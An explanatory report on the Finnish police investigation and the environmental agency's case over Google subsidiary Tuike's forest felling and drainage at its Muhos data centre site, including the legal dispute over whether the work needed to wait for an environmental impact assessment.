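# The Finnish police investigation of Google's data centre site at Muhos

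## What happened at Muhos, and who is involved

Tuike Finland (Tuike), a subsidiary of Google, plans to build a data centre at Muhos, a municipality near the city of Oulu in northern Finland. It felled about 330 hectares of forest there before completing the environmental impact assessment (EIA) that Finnish law required. On 6 October 2026 the state agency that supervises environmental law, Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (LVV), called on Tuike to stop the preparatory work, and on 14 October Tuike confirmed that it had stopped. On 29 October the Oulu police announced a criminal investigation into how the company drained the site and managed its water. LVV is handling a separate administrative case about the felling. No court has found either the felling or the drainage unlawful.

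Police suspect that the company breached the Water Act and damaged the environment as a result, according to Detective Superintendent Kari Pakanen, quoted in *Finland launches criminal probe into land clearance for Google data centre* (Lehto and Luoma, 2026). *Finland launches criminal probe of suspected environmental damage at Google data centre* (Lehto and Luoma, 2026) quotes a written statement in which police said they would examine drainage and water management "among other things". They may add other offences as the investigation continues, according to *Finnish police open investigation into Google’s Muhos data centre site* (Stanciuc, 2026). When they announced the investigation, they named shortcomings only in drainage and water management and did not mention tree felling as one.

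### The company, the municipality and the authorities

Google belongs to the American group Alphabet. Tuike is the developer of both sites, so LVV addresses its demands to Tuike, and the police are investigating work on Tuike's building site. Google, however, has made most of the public statements.

Muhos has about 9,000 residents. Google bought roughly 1,000 hectares there in November 2024, according to *Rakennusteollisuuden yritykset varaavat jo tontteja Muhokselta* (Vainio and Uusitalo, 2026). The project area covers about 571 hectares of that land, according to the ELY Centre's opinion on ymparisto.fi, the Finnish environmental administration's website. It lies about four kilometres north-east of the centre of Muhos, between the river Oulujoki, the boundary with the municipality of Utajärvi and a railway line. Finnish municipalities draw up local zoning plans and grant building permits,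 so Muhos is an authority in a project it also hopes to gain from. The municipal manager, Kimmo Hinno, called Google's investment "a landmark moment".

Tuike's second site is at Otanmäki in Kajaani, a city further inland. The plan is for eight server buildings on 405 hectares, according to *Kajaani-Otanmäki Palvelinkeskus -hankkeen YVA-arviointiohjelma* (2025), a statement from Luonnonvarakeskus, the state's natural resources research institute. Tuike felled a little under 200 hectares at Otanmäki. LVV called for work to stop at both sites, but the police are investigating only the Muhos site.

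LVV began work on 1 January 2026 and supervises health care, alcohol licensing and workplace safety as well as the environment. Before then, regional state authorities called ELY Centres oversaw impact assessments, so the Muhos assessment began under the ELY Centre for North Ostrobothnia and passed to LVV partway through.

The Oulu police are running the criminal investigation. They received five requests to investigate and are handling them as one case, according to Demokraatti's *Esitutkinta ympäristön turmelemisesta Googlen datakeskustyömaalla* (2026). LVV had announced a week earlier that it had requested an investigation.

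### Why Google wants to build in northern Finland

A data centre is one or more buildings full of computer servers that store data and run online services. Tuike plans nine server buildings at Muhos, with supporting facilities. Google says its new Finnish infrastructure will power products such as Search, Maps, YouTube and its AI system Gemini. Servers run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator must remove. A good location therefore has plenty of reliable electricity and an easy way to cool the servers.

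Freezing air can help cool data centre equipment, and winter temperatures in northern Finland fall well below minus 10 degrees Celsius, as Lehto noted in *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure and buy nuclear power*. Finland's nuclear plants supply large amounts of low-carbon electricity. Lehto and Luoma also list the government's support for AI projects among the country's attractions.

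Most of these advantages hold for the south of Finland too, and Google already has a data centre at Hamina, on the south coast. The case for the north depends more on the electricity grid. Google chose its locations together with Fingrid, the company that runs the national transmission grid, and Business Finland, the state's investment promotion agency. Fingrid's chief executive, Asta Sihvonen-Punkka, described the north as "production dominated", with significant grid capacity for new consumption. A large user close to the power plants saves Fingrid some of the cost of sending electricity south, and Google makes the same argument for its choice. Both organisations have an interest in presenting the arrangement well, but their claims are plausible.

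The north also has space. The project areas at Muhos and Otanmäki together cover almost ten square kilometres. *Muhos, Finland* (2026), Google's web page about the project for local readers, cites as reasons the community and its skilled workforce, a business-friendly environment, and the prospect of a "hub for the circular economy", in which local industries would reuse waste heat from the servers. This explanation mentions neither land nor the grid.

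### The investment announced in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Google (2026) announced plans to invest at least 13 billion euros (about 15 billion dollars) in digital infrastructure in Finland during 2027 and 2028. It called this its largest single investment in Europe. The plans cover Hamina, where Google bought a former paper mill in 2009 and converted it, and Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala, which are to get new data centres.

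Google did not publish a figure for Muhos. When Vainio and Uusitalo asked the municipalities how the money would be split between them, officials either did not know or did not want to say. Google's descriptions of the total also differ slightly. In the press release, support for clean energy is additional to the €13 billion, whereas Koley (2026), in *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment*, a post by a Google vice president, counts clean energy projects and local partnerships as part of it.

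The largest of the power contracts is a power purchase agreement under which Google will buy electricity from the Finnish energy company Fortum over the long term. According to Fortum's *Inside information* (2026), the contract lasts 22 years, starts with a smaller volume in 2028 and covers half the capacity of the Loviisa nuclear power plant from 2030 to 2049. Loviisa has two 507-megawatt reactors, so Google's share is equivalent to one reactor, or roughly 4 terawatt-hours a year. Fortum says the plant, which provides a tenth of Finland's electricity, could not run beyond 2030 without an investment programme that the contract makes possible. Fortum expects the contract to add only 10 megawatts of capacity at the plant, so most of what Google is paying for is generation that Finland already has and might otherwise lose.

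Google also signed wind power contracts with Valorem and Suomen Hyötytuuli, bringing the new onshore wind capacity it supports to 629 megawatts. A 94-megawatt battery near the Kajaani site is due to start operating in late 2027. Google has not disclosed how much electricity the data centres will use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites*). Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the new supply matches the new demand.

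In the same announcement, Google promised to restore former forestry land next to all four sites. On its Muhos web page that month, it described the activity there as "preliminary infrastructure development", in full compliance with its permits. Vainio and Uusitalo reported on 12 September that the trees were already down and earthworks had begun, although nobody had applied for a building permit. On 18 September, nine days after the announcement, LVV asked Tuike and the two municipalities to account for the work. The assessments for both sites were still unfinished.

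### How an environmental impact assessment works

An EIA provides information for decisions that others make. It does not grant or refuse permission, so a developer who has completed one still needs the usual permits.

The developer first writes an assessment programme, a plan of what it will study. The programme describes the project, lists the effects to investigate, such as those on water, wildlife and neighbours, and sets out the alternatives to compare, which normally include not building at all. At Otanmäki, for example, Tuike proposed to compare putting up all the buildings at once with putting them up one at a time.

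Next, the supervising authority publishes the programme and asks residents, associations and other authorities for comments. At Muhos, the ELY Centre for North Ostrobothnia opened this stage with a public notice on 29 September 2025 (Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus, *YVA-kuulutus*, 2025). Two months later it gathered the responses in a 16-page appendix (Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus, 2025). One respondent noted that the programme included only three of the hydropower plants on the Oulujoki, namely Montta, Pyhäkoski and Pälli. This matters because a data centre and a power plant can affect the same river, and a study that leaves one of them out may underestimate the combined effect. After considering the comments, the authority gives its opinion on what the developer should add or correct.

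The developer then carries out the studies and writes the assessment report, which gives the results, compares the alternatives and proposes ways to reduce harm. The authority publishes the report, consults the public a second time, and ends the procedure with a reasoned conclusion, which is its own judgement of the project's significant effects. Permit authorities must take the report and the conclusion into account, and may not grant permits for the project until they have both. When LVV called for the halt in October 2026, it expected the reports on Muhos and Otanmäki to be ready before the end of the year.

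The order of events matters because, as Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (2026) explained, the procedure is meant to ensure that a project's likely significant effects are assessed before any decisions on it and before any substantial preparatory work. Tommi Muilu, who heads the agency's environmental department, argued that large-scale preparation can weaken an assessment's influence on the project and leave fewer chances to consider alternatives and prevent harm. For example, once a developer has cleared a forest, nobody can survey the birds that nested there or decide to leave part of it standing, and regrowth takes decades. The assessment can still recommend repairs, but it comes too late to inform some of the choices it was meant to inform.

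Google, however, has said it believed that forest use notices under the Forest Act, together with section 109 of the Building Act, allowed it to fell the trees and prepare the ground, Demokraatti reported. The disagreement seems to be about whether a landowner may do this kind of work while an assessment is under way, or whether work at this scale already counts as starting the project under assessment.

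### The administrative case and the criminal case

LVV's administrative case aims to bring the work into line with the law. The agency has to decide whether the work may continue and what the company must do to repair any damage. It does not have to show that anyone is guilty.

On 6 October LVV issued a suspension notice, a formal call to stop work that precedes any enforceable order, though Lehto and Luoma wrote that it "ordered" Google to halt. LVV invited Tuike to explain itself and asked whether it intended to comply. The agency said it preferred voluntary correction. If Tuike refused, LVV would consider administrative compulsion, an enforceable order to comply with the law that LVV could back with a conditional fine. A company pays such a fine only if it disobeys the order, so the fine is meant to secure compliance and carries no finding of guilt. Tuike suspended the preparatory work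 at both sites.

A criminal case is meant to establish whether someone has committed an offence and, if so, to punish it. Finnish police open a pre-trial investigation when there is reason to suspect an offence, which requires far less proof than a conviction. They collect evidence and pass it to a prosecutor, who decides whether to bring charges, and only a court can convict. The suspected offence at Muhos is impairment of the environment. Pakanen told Lehto and Luoma that a guilty finding could lead to a corporate fine, the criminal penalty for companies, but declined to say whether any individuals could become targets of the investigation.

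The two cases are separate. Pakanen said that any permits to restart the work are a matter for LVV, so Tuike could in principle resume building while the criminal investigation continues. A prosecutor's decision not to bring charges would not lift the halt. The police hope to finish in 2027 and promised an update in December 2026. LVV asked Tuike to keep the work suspended until the EIAs are complete.

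The LVV and police cases both concern the ditches at Muhos. LVV's suspension notice covers ditching and earthmoving as well as tree removal, and the agency has separately assessed Tuike's plans for the water on the site. When the police announced their investigation, they had named no suspected offence for the felling itself.

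## The land purchase, the planning and the unfinished assessment, 2024 to spring 2026

The forest that Tuike felled at Muhos belonged to the Finnish state until late 2024. Metsähallitus, the state enterprise that manages public forests, had used it mostly for commercial forestry. On 28 November 2024 the government gave Metsähallitus permission to sell Google four parcels in Muhos and Kajaani (Metsähallitus, 2024). The parcels covered about 1,400 hectares and cost Google more than 27 million euros, or roughly 19,000 euros a hectare. About 1,000 of those hectares are in Muhos, and the other 400 or so are in Kajaani.

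The government had to approve the deal because the land was state property, but the sale was an ordinary private contract. Metsähallitus sold the areas as "raw land", and Google still needed statutory land use planning before it could use them for data centres, according to *Finland approves sale of land areas to Google*, a trade site's reprint of the announcement. Google had not yet decided to build, and Antti Järvinen, its country director in Finland, called the purchase "the first step in a long process". The purchase gave Google a landowner's ordinary rights over the forest. Google's later defence of the felling draws on those rights, since it relies partly on notices under the Forest Act.

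The project began before the sale. Sivula (2026), in *Näin Googlen hanke eteni Muhoksella*, a timeline for the regional newspaper Kaleva, traced it back several years to the development of the national grid and the Pyhänselkä substation, and said it started in secret. Field surveys support the early start. Surveyors looked for flying squirrels in spring 2024 and mapped the vegetation that June, five months before the government approved the sale. They also counted birds that year as background for a change to the local zoning. The survey dates come from Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus' *Yhteysviranomaisen lausunto ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta* (2025), the statement that the ELY Centre for North Ostrobothnia sent to Tuike on 28 November 2025.

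### Zoning at Muhos

The municipality prepared a general plan for the area, which sets out the broad use of the land, and a detailed plan, which specifies what a developer may build on it. The draft general plan is dated 15 January 2025, seven weeks after the government's decision on the sale, and the draft detailed plan is dated 14 April 2025. Both appear among the maps in Tuike Finland's *Palvelinkeskus, Muhos* (2025), an annex to the assessment programme. Muhos had approved the detailed plan by early November 2026, but it was not yet legally final, according to Demokraatti's *STT* (2026), a story from the Finnish news agency STT.

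Zoning and the EIA ran in parallel, with zoning ahead. Officials from the municipality, the region and the ELY Centre met Tuike and its consultants on 13 August 2025, before the EIA formally began, and discussed how the two timetables fitted together. The regional council later asked Muhos to take the EIA studies into account in its zoning, as far as they were ready in time. When Muhos approved the plan, it could draw on the surveys of 2024 and 2025, but the assessment was not complete. Demokraatti's *LVV* (2026) reported that on 24 November 2026 construction was still on hold until the EIA was complete.

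### What the assessment programme contained

Tuike started the EIA on 16 September 2025 by submitting its assessment programme to the ELY Centre, with the engineering firm Sweco as its consultant. Tuike had not yet made a final investment decision.

The programme compares alternatives for cooling and for construction, alongside the option of not building at all:

- **Cooling:** either cooling towers supplied with water pumped from the Oulujoki, or air cooling supplemented by water chillers.
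- **Construction:** either one server building at a time, or several at once.

The cooling choice largely determines how the finished data centre would affect the river. The regional council estimated the water demand at about 20 million cubic metres a year, an average of about 630 litres a second. Fortum, which runs hydropower plants on the Oulujoki, preferred air cooling because it would have no substantial effect on the water. The construction choice determines how much noise, traffic and earthmoving the neighbours would face at the same time. There are 18 permanent homes and 15 holiday homes within a kilometre of the site.

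The Muhos project required an EIA because of its emergency power supply. The ELY Centre applied point 7a of the first annex to the EIA Act. Kainuun ELY-keskus' *Yhteysviranomaisen lausunto ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta* (2025), the equivalent statement for Otanmäki, explains that this point covers boilers and power plants with a fuel input of at least 300 megawatts. A data centre needs generators to keep its servers running in a power cut, and at Otanmäki the planned generators together exceed that limit. The Act has a separate limit for clearing forest, which became important in April 2026.

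The programme describes the land at Muhos as mostly drained peatland, young commercial forest, clear-cuts and saplings, so much of it was already drained and used for forestry when Google bought it. Surveyors still marked out 13 sites of natural value. They found one breeding place of the moor frog, a strictly protected species, and only a few northern bats, but no flying squirrels or signs of otters. The zoning surveys also located goshawk and honey buzzard nests near the project area.

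One resident objected that the proposed water pipe would run through the middle of an old courtship site of the capercaillie, a large forest grouse. Tuike had little evidence on this point. The natural resources institute, Luonnonvarakeskus, warned in *Lausuntopyyntö Tuike Finland Oy:n Muhoksen palvelinkeskushankkeen YVA-ohjelmasta* (2025) that grouse numbers and the visibility of their courtship vary from year to year, so a single season's survey can be misleading.

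The weaknesses were greater for soil and bedrock. The Geological Survey of Finland told the ELY Centre that an electromagnetic map indicated black schist, a sulphur-bearing rock, in the middle of the site, and that the soil above might contain sulphur from it. Most of the soil is sandy till, but the site is close to an area of acid sulphate soils. Black schist and acid sulphate soils can both make runoff acidic when they are dug up or drained. The Geological Survey advised mapping the black schist in more detail before any digging or quarrying.

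The environmental office for the Oulu region was more critical. It thought the programme covered the most important subjects but found its treatment of black schist inadequate. The office said that a belt of the rock crosses the site from north-west to south-east, and that geological and geochemical studies were essential for judging the risk. It added that piling up sulphur-rich black schist would require an environmental permit.

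For surface water, Tuike promised to model stormwater (rain and meltwater runoff) and produce a plan for managing it. It also planned to survey water plants and bottom-dwelling animals. The programme did not explain how the stormwater work would be done or where the surveys would take place. The fisheries authority found that the programme did not cover the project's possible effects on fish, fishing or aquatic life at all.

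Hydropower has already removed the rapids from the middle and upper Oulujoki, and the lower river has the second-worst of five biological ratings because its original habitats have disappeared. Fortum also pointed to the fish farm at Montta, which raises salmon and trout to restock the river and the sea off Oulu. The farm takes its water from the river and already had trouble keeping fish alive when the water grew warm, so heat from a data centre could kill more of them.

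### What the ELY Centre required

The ELY Centre accepted the programme as broadly meeting the legal requirements and told Tuike to carry out the assessment with its comments in mind. It wanted a fuller description of almost everything, including the size of the buildings, the routes of the power lines and the reasons for the water intake's location. It also told Tuike to state how much electricity the data centre would use, which the programme had left out. The regional branch of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation had estimated 1 to 1.3 gigawatts from the details Tuike did give.

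The ELY Centre agreed with the regional environmental office about the soils. It said Tuike should map the black schist and acid sulphate soils in the project area, assess their effects and propose measures to prevent harm to the water. Its wording was mostly advisory, and it asked for this work in the assessment report without making it a condition for starting work on the ground. The Geological Survey had given more urgent advice, to map the soils before digging, and the ELY Centre urged Tuike to take that advice into account.

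On runoff, the ELY Centre asked for an estimate of the area that roofs and asphalt would seal. It told Tuike to follow the comments of the state transport infrastructure agency, which wanted a stormwater plan based on conditions across the whole catchment and the expected volumes and flows. In its comments on vegetation, the ELY Centre also asked Tuike to examine changes in the water balance and the washing out of solid matter. Solids in the runoff became one of the first complaints about the site the following summer.

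The Pohjois-Pohjanmaa ELY Centre asked for less on timing. Tuike had to describe the construction phases and how they overlapped and, because it was still planning the work, assess them by their largest possible effects. The ELY Centre did not discuss felling or ditching carried out before the EIA ended. This does not amount to permission, because the ELY Centre was commenting on a plan for a study. The two construction alternatives it was considering concerned the order of the buildings, and neither, as the statement describes them, involved clearing the site during the study.

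Several of the requests also make most sense if the forest was still standing. The ELY Centre wanted a description of the trees and their extent, a calculation of the deforestation and lost carbon storage, and a more reliable judgement of whether lynx depended on the area. It said an EIA works best as a planning tool, so that the developer can drop unsuitable solutions as the results come in.

### The parallel assessment at Otanmäki

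Tuike's EIA at Otanmäki was almost three months ahead of the one at Muhos. The ELY Centre for Kainuu, the region around Kajaani, gave its statement on the Otanmäki EIA on 19 September 2025, three days after Tuike submitted the Muhos programme.

| | Muhos | Otanmäki |
|---|---|---|
| Project area | about 571 hectares | 405 hectares |
| Server buildings | nine | eight |
| Water source, if water-cooled | the river Oulujoki | the lake Oulujärvi |
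| Programme submitted | 16 September 2025 | 25 June 2025 |
| Responses from organisations | 16 | 17 |
| Opinions from the public | 3 | 8 |
| ELY Centre's statement | 28 November 2025 | 19 September 2025 |

The meeting at Otanmäki drew 67 people in person, including officials and company representatives, whereas only eight members of the public came to the one in Muhos, with another 26 online. Residents at Otanmäki worried mainly about the shallow bay from which Tuike proposed to take its cooling water. At the same meeting, on 14 August 2025, the consultant cut the estimate of annual water use from 40 million cubic metres to 20 million. Luonnonvarakeskus still relied on the higher figure in the comments it submitted two weeks later.

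Attendees also heard that only the EIA was under way and that nobody had yet decided to carry out the project. Within about a year, Tuike had felled forest at both sites.

### The request of April 2026

Tuike's contractors began felling at Muhos in March 2026. On 30 April Tuike wrote to LVV, which had taken over from the ELY Centre, about whether the felling needed an EIA. The newspaper Helsingin Sanomat made the letter public in September. Peltonen (2026), in *HS*, summarised the newspaper's findings for Kaleva.

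Whether the early phase of the project needed an EIA depended on the EIA Act's limit for clearing forest. The Act requires an EIA when someone permanently removes the trees from a continuous area of more than 200 hectares, and Tuike planned to clear 330. The consulting firm Ramboll drew up arguments for why the early phase could go ahead without one, including that Tuike would not be harvesting the timber for sale. Tuike read the rule as covering the extraction of natural resources, not the cutting of trees to make room for a building.

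This argument has some logic, since a developer who clears a building site wants the land and may regard the wood as a by-product. However, buyers including the forest companies UPM and Stora Enso did purchase timber from the site. The limit, as Peltonen describes it, also covers the permanent loss of a large area of forest, which is the same wherever the wood goes.

LVV rejected the idea in May. STT, which obtained emails through an information request, reported that LVV had told Tuike it could not go ahead without waiting for the EIA. In one email, Julia Payne, a strategic negotiator at Google, wrote that LVV had said the project still needed an EIA because of the number of hectares.

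STT's story of 6 November 2026 described the April letter as a request for an exemption. STT corrected this on 25 November. Tuike had asked LVV for a case-specific decision, according to the correction printed in Kaleva (*Oikaisu*, 2026). Peltonen had also called the letter an attempt to get an exemption, but quoted the Finnish word *tarveharkinta*, an assessment of whether something is needed, which fits the corrected version better.

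The original wording, which described a request for an exemption, made the letter look like an admission that the felling needed an EIA, because a company that asks for an exemption accepts that the rule applies to it. The corrected wording describes a request for a case-specific decision, in which a company asks the authority to determine whether the rule applies. The correction did not change STT's account of LVV's reply or of the work that followed.

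### Google's worry about delay

On 28 May Payne emailed Mikko Kari, the municipality's technical director, in response to LVV's position. "Yes, we are aware", she wrote, adding a sad face and saying that it would really delay the project. Uusitalo (2026), in *Muhoksen kunta tiesi, että datakeskustyömaa oli vaikeuksissa hulevesien kanssa jo elokuussa*, also reported that Google had been concerned that following the authorities' guidance might delay the project. Kari received the email, so the municipality also knew about LVV's position in May.

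The worry was realistic, because Tuike had still not finished the assessment report in October 2026, and waiting for the whole EIA would have pushed the felling into 2027. Google wanted to be building by then, according to Koley's timetable.

### What the company knew before it felled

Tuike knew from the start that the data centre needed an EIA, because it began the procedure itself six months before the first trees were felled. This alone does not show that it knew the felling had to wait. None of the published documents contradicts Google's claim that it believed in March and April 2026 that it could go ahead. But the letter of 30 April shows that Tuike considered the question open enough to commission legal arguments and put them to LVV. By then it had been felling for weeks, though it could have asked before it started.

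From May onwards the claim is much harder to sustain. LVV had answered, Google's negotiator had acknowledged the answer in writing, and the felling continued until August. The messages show that Google knew LVV thought the felling required an EIA, which is weaker than STT's conclusion that Google knew it did. Google might still have believed its own reading of the law was correct, but the parts of Payne's reply that STT quoted contain no such objection. She expected a delay, which would follow only if Google intended to wait.

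Neither Peltonen nor STT says how much Tuike had felled by late May, which would help to show how much this matters. If Tuike had already cleared most of the 330 hectares, it did most of the damage before it had LVV's answer. If it had cleared less than 200 hectares, it could have stopped below the limit. Tuike says the felling at Otanmäki, by contrast, stayed under the limit.

The soil evidence is relevant to the drainage, which the police are investigating. The ELY Centre addressed its statement to Tuike, so the company had written warnings about black schist and acid sulphate soils at least three months before the felling began. It could not reasonably claim that acidic runoff was unforeseeable. However, the ELY Centre had asked for the soil mapping as part of an assessment report that Tuike had not yet finished, so the statement cannot show whether Tuike ignored the warnings or took precautions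 that proved inadequate.

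## The felling and the halt to the work, up to October 2026

### From the first trees to the first ditches

Google told LVV on 14 October that felling began in early March 2026 at both Muhos and Otanmäki, the news agency STT reported in Demokraatti's *Näin Google selittää hakkuitaan viranomaisille* (2026). Tuike's contractors did the felling at Muhos. Satellite data found by Helsingin Sanomat show that it continued there until August, as STT reported in Demokraatti's *Muhoksen Google-työmaahakkuilta puuttui vaikutusarviointi* (2026).

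At first the contractors left standing some areas that matter for biodiversity. In July they felled those too, against the nature survey's recommendation, according to an article in *Ympäristö nyt* that tracked the felling with satellite images (Halkka, 2026). Such recommendations do not bind landowners, but by July LVV had already told Tuike that the project needed an EIA, which could still have protected these areas.

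Work on the ground came later. Google says that in early June the municipality's building control authority confirmed which works Tuike could do at Muhos without a building permit or a landscape work permit, including stripping the topsoil, making haul roads, digging ditches and quarrying. Later that month Google gave notice that it was starting, and the authority confirmed the scope of the work.

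By early October LVV had concluded that large-scale preparation had taken place at both sites. Besides the felling, it listed topsoil stripping, site roads, storage areas, changes to ditches and culverts, and stormwater arrangements.

### The area and the number of trees

Google confirmed to the public broadcaster Yle that 330 hectares had been felled at Muhos and just under 200 at Kajaani, where the Otanmäki site lies. Campaigners have also estimated the number of trees felled, and the Guardian brought their figures to an international audience. InternetUA's *У Фінляндії розслідують вирубку лісу для датацентру Google* (2026) summarised the Guardian's report.

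| | Muhos | Otanmäki |
|---|---|---|
| Project area | about 571 hectares | 405 hectares |
| Felled area | 330 hectares | just under 200 hectares |
| Felled area relative to project area | about 58% | just under half |
| Campaigners' estimate of trees felled | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Trees per hectare, by division | about 760 | slightly over 750 |

The two densities are almost identical. The campaigners most likely assumed about 750 trees a hectare, multiplied that by each area and rounded the result. At that density, 330 hectares would hold 247,500 trees. But the state had managed both forests, so two separate counts could also have produced similar densities.

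A density of 750 trees a hectare is plausible for Finnish commercial forest. Foresters commonly plant around 2,000 seedlings a hectare, thin the young stand to roughly 1,000 trees, and have several hundred left by the final felling. So the estimate would fit a forest already thinned at least once.

The number of trees felled could be well above or below 250,000, because much of the land at Muhos was young forest, clear-cuts and saplings. A recent clear-cut has almost no trees, while a sapling stand may have well over 1,000 stems a hectare, so the total depends on the mix and on whether saplings count as trees. The area figures are much more certain, and the legal limit is in hectares.

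### Forestry, clearing and site preparation

Finnish law treats felling differently depending on what the owner will do with the land afterwards. The Forest Act governs felling for forestry, in which the owner sells the timber and must then get a new forest growing. Before felling, the owner files a forest use notice (*metsänkäyttöilmoitus*) with the Finnish Forest Centre, stating where and how the felling will take place. The notice is not a permit application, and large clear-cuts routinely go ahead with only this notice.

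Clearing for construction permanently removes the forest. An owner can file a forest use notice for this kind of felling too, but the notice deals only with the Forest Act and does not settle whether the project needs an EIA or a permit under another law.

The Building Act has a separate rule for preparing a site in section 109, whose current wording comes from *Laki rakentamislain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2024). A developer may dig, quarry, fell trees and do similar preparatory work before construction starts, provided they notify the building control authority before this work begins and follow the rules on landscape work permits.

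A landscape work permit (*maisematyölupa*) is a municipal permit for earthmoving or felling that alters the landscape. Developers need one mainly where a detailed plan is in force or a general plan requires it. The detailed plan at Muhos was not yet legally final in November 2026, which may explain why the building control authority did not ask for this permit in June.

### Google's case

Google relies on the forest use notices and section 109 together. It says it had active discussions with the competent authorities, from which it and its local planning advisers understood that everyone agreed the work was lawful.

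The events of June give this some support. Google says the building control authority confirmed a list of works. It also says a land use specialist at LVV told it the "planned works" could begin during the EIA if they complied with section 109. A company could reasonably find that reassuring, because LVV also supervises EIAs. However, the specialist's answer was conditional, and Google has not specified which works it covered. Demokraatti also pointed out that the felling had started months earlier.

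The dates are a more serious problem for the defence. Section 109 requires notice before work begins, but the notice and confirmations that Google describes at Muhos date from June, three months after the first trees were felled. They can support Google's defence of the topsoil stripping, roads and ditches. For the trees felled between March and June, Google has to rely mainly on the forest use notices. Its reply gave little background on the felling and much more detail on the meetings and notices about the later work.

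The forest use notices also seem to conflict with Tuike's argument in April that it was making room for buildings, not harvesting timber for sale. In October Google defended the same felling partly under the Forest Act. Both arguments can hold, since a forest use notice may cover land that is changing use. But the more clearly Tuike was clearing a building site, the less the Forest Act helps it with the EIA.

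The building control authority's June confirmation is also weaker than it looks. *Laki ympäristövaikutusten arviointimenettelystä* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2017), the EIA Act as Parliament passed it, bans granting permits or making comparable decisions before the assessment is complete. The confirmation therefore came too early if it was such a decision, and it was not a permit at all if it only acknowledged a notice.

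Muhos also had a financial interest in the project through a 26-million-euro land use agreement with Tuike. This does not show that the confirmation was biased. To keep the two roles separate, the Building Act bars the municipal executive from acting as the building control authority.

It is less clear whether section 109 applies before a developer has a building permit. The municipality of Askola in southern Finland takes a narrow approach in *Aloittamisoikeus* (2026), its guidance for people building their own houses. They may dig, quarry and fell trees once they have a permit, even if it is not yet legally final. Nobody had applied for a building permit at Muhos by mid-September, so the preparation there would not have met this condition. But Google has the stronger argument on this point, because Askola's guidance concerns detached houses and does not bind Muhos, and the wording of section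 109 contains no such condition.

### LVV's case

LVV holds that the EIA should cover large preparatory works, because they change the environment and have effects that the assessment is supposed to identify. Section 15 of the EIA Act supports this view by requiring the developer to investigate a project's effects as early as possible in the planning, while the alternatives are still open. At Muhos one of the alternatives was not to build, but Tuike had felled more than half of the project area before anyone could compare that option with the others.

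One of the two ways LVV can apply the Act to the felling is to treat it as a project in its own right. The 200-hectare limit is in item 2(f) of the Act's list of projects that always need an EIA. This item covers the permanent alteration of forest, mire or wetland, and explicitly includes permanent removal of the trees. An ordinary clear-cut of any size falls outside it if the owner lets the forest grow back. Muhos is well over the limit if the 330 hectares count as one continuous area, and because the topsoil was stripped, it is hard to describe the change as temporary.

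Tuike's contrary reading has some basis in the text, because item 2(f) comes under the heading "extraction and processing of natural resources". But the item also covers draining untouched mires, which involves no extraction. Its wording concerns what happens to the land, so the heading is a poor reason to exclude a building site.

The other way is to treat the felling as the first stage of the data centre, which already needed an EIA because of its emergency generators. This argument does not depend on the 200-hectare limit, so LVV needs it at Otanmäki, where the felled area was just below the limit. LVV called for a halt at both sites, which showed that it was not relying on the limit alone. This argument is also simpler, since Tuike had no reason to clear either site except to build a data centre there.

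LVV's answer to Tuike in May fits this approach, although STT published two versions of it on 28 September. In the earlier version, LVV said it did not need to make an individual decision and that the assessment had to follow the normal procedure, partly because of the size of the felling area. The later version, in Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Googlen datakeskushankkeen hakkuille Muhoksella ei herunut poikkeuslupaa* (2026), kept only the first of these statements.

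In the context of the Act, that statement suggests there was no permission. Authorities decide case by case only on projects that are not on the list. The Muhos data centre was on the list and its EIA had begun, so LVV had nothing to decide. A developer can appeal to an administrative court against an individual decision, but LVV's answer gave Tuike no such decision to challenge.

The weak point in LVV's case is that the EIA Act, as passed in 2017, does not expressly forbid a developer to start work before the assessment is complete. The ban on early permits applies to authorities. Google could cite Section 15's mention of the project's "other preparation" as a sign that some preparation may run alongside the EIA. The section's only firm deadline is that the assessment must be available when an authority decides on a permit.

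Section 35 partly fills the gap. It allows the supervising authority to stop a project started before the required assessment, a power that would make little sense if developers were free to start early. However, it covers only projects that need no permit. Muhos is a difficult case because the preparatory work may need no permit, while the data centre needs several. LVV's reading serves the purpose of the Act better, but a court could adopt it only by interpreting the Act.

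### From the information requests to the suspension notice

The dispute became public on 17 September, when STT reported that the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation suspected illegal felling at Muhos and possibly at Kajaani. The company denied breaking the law, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Luonnonsuojeluliitto* (2026).

The next day, a Friday, LVV sent information requests to Tuike, Muhos and Kajaani, including the two municipalities' building control authorities. Google held a public event in Muhos the same day, where specialists answered questions in a lorry that was too small for the crowd. Google's data centre director, Jukka Vainonen, would not discuss the felling, according to *Googlen datakeskustilaisuus veti väkeä Muhoksella* (Koskela and Virtanen, 2026).

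Tuike told LVV that it had looked into the matter carefully before starting and found its approach entirely legal and appropriate. Helsingin Sanomat then asked Sari Myllyoja, who heads the LVV unit responsible, whether Tuike had felled the forest without an EIA despite LVV's answer in May. "It does look a bit like that", Myllyoja replied, but did not say whether the explanations LVV had received were sufficient.

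On 6 October LVV issued a suspension notice for each site. It called on Tuike to halt, until the EIAs were complete, preparatory work that significantly changed the environment. The work was to stop "immediately", and by 23 October at the latest. Tuike had until 14 October to reply in writing.

The notices covered:

- removing trees and topsoil
- digging, quarrying and crushing rock
- moving soil and digging ditches
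- building site roads and storage areas

Tuike could carry on with planning, measurements, soil investigations and other work that had minor, easily reversible effects. This exemption was useful for the assessment, because Tuike still had to map the black schist and acid sulphate soils at Muhos. But a stripped and ditched site still needs maintenance when work stops, and runoff continues. Later in October LVV asked Tuike to explain by 5 November what maintenance and environmental protection work it might do during the halt to prevent further damage.

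### Whether the notice was an order

Many reports described the notice as an order. The Guardian, as relayed by InternetUA, reported that the authorities had ordered Google to suspend work. In Finland, the headline of Sivula's timeline also attributed the halt to an order from the authorities, and the article's summary called the felling unauthorised. Kaleva wrote in its headline on 6 October that the work "must" stop, but the text below correctly described a notice and LVV's hope for voluntary correction.

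LVV used the word *kehotus*, which means an exhortation or a call to act. Tuike would not have been fined simply for ignoring it. The pressure came from the possibility that LVV would turn next to administrative compulsion, which would have required a separate, binding decision.

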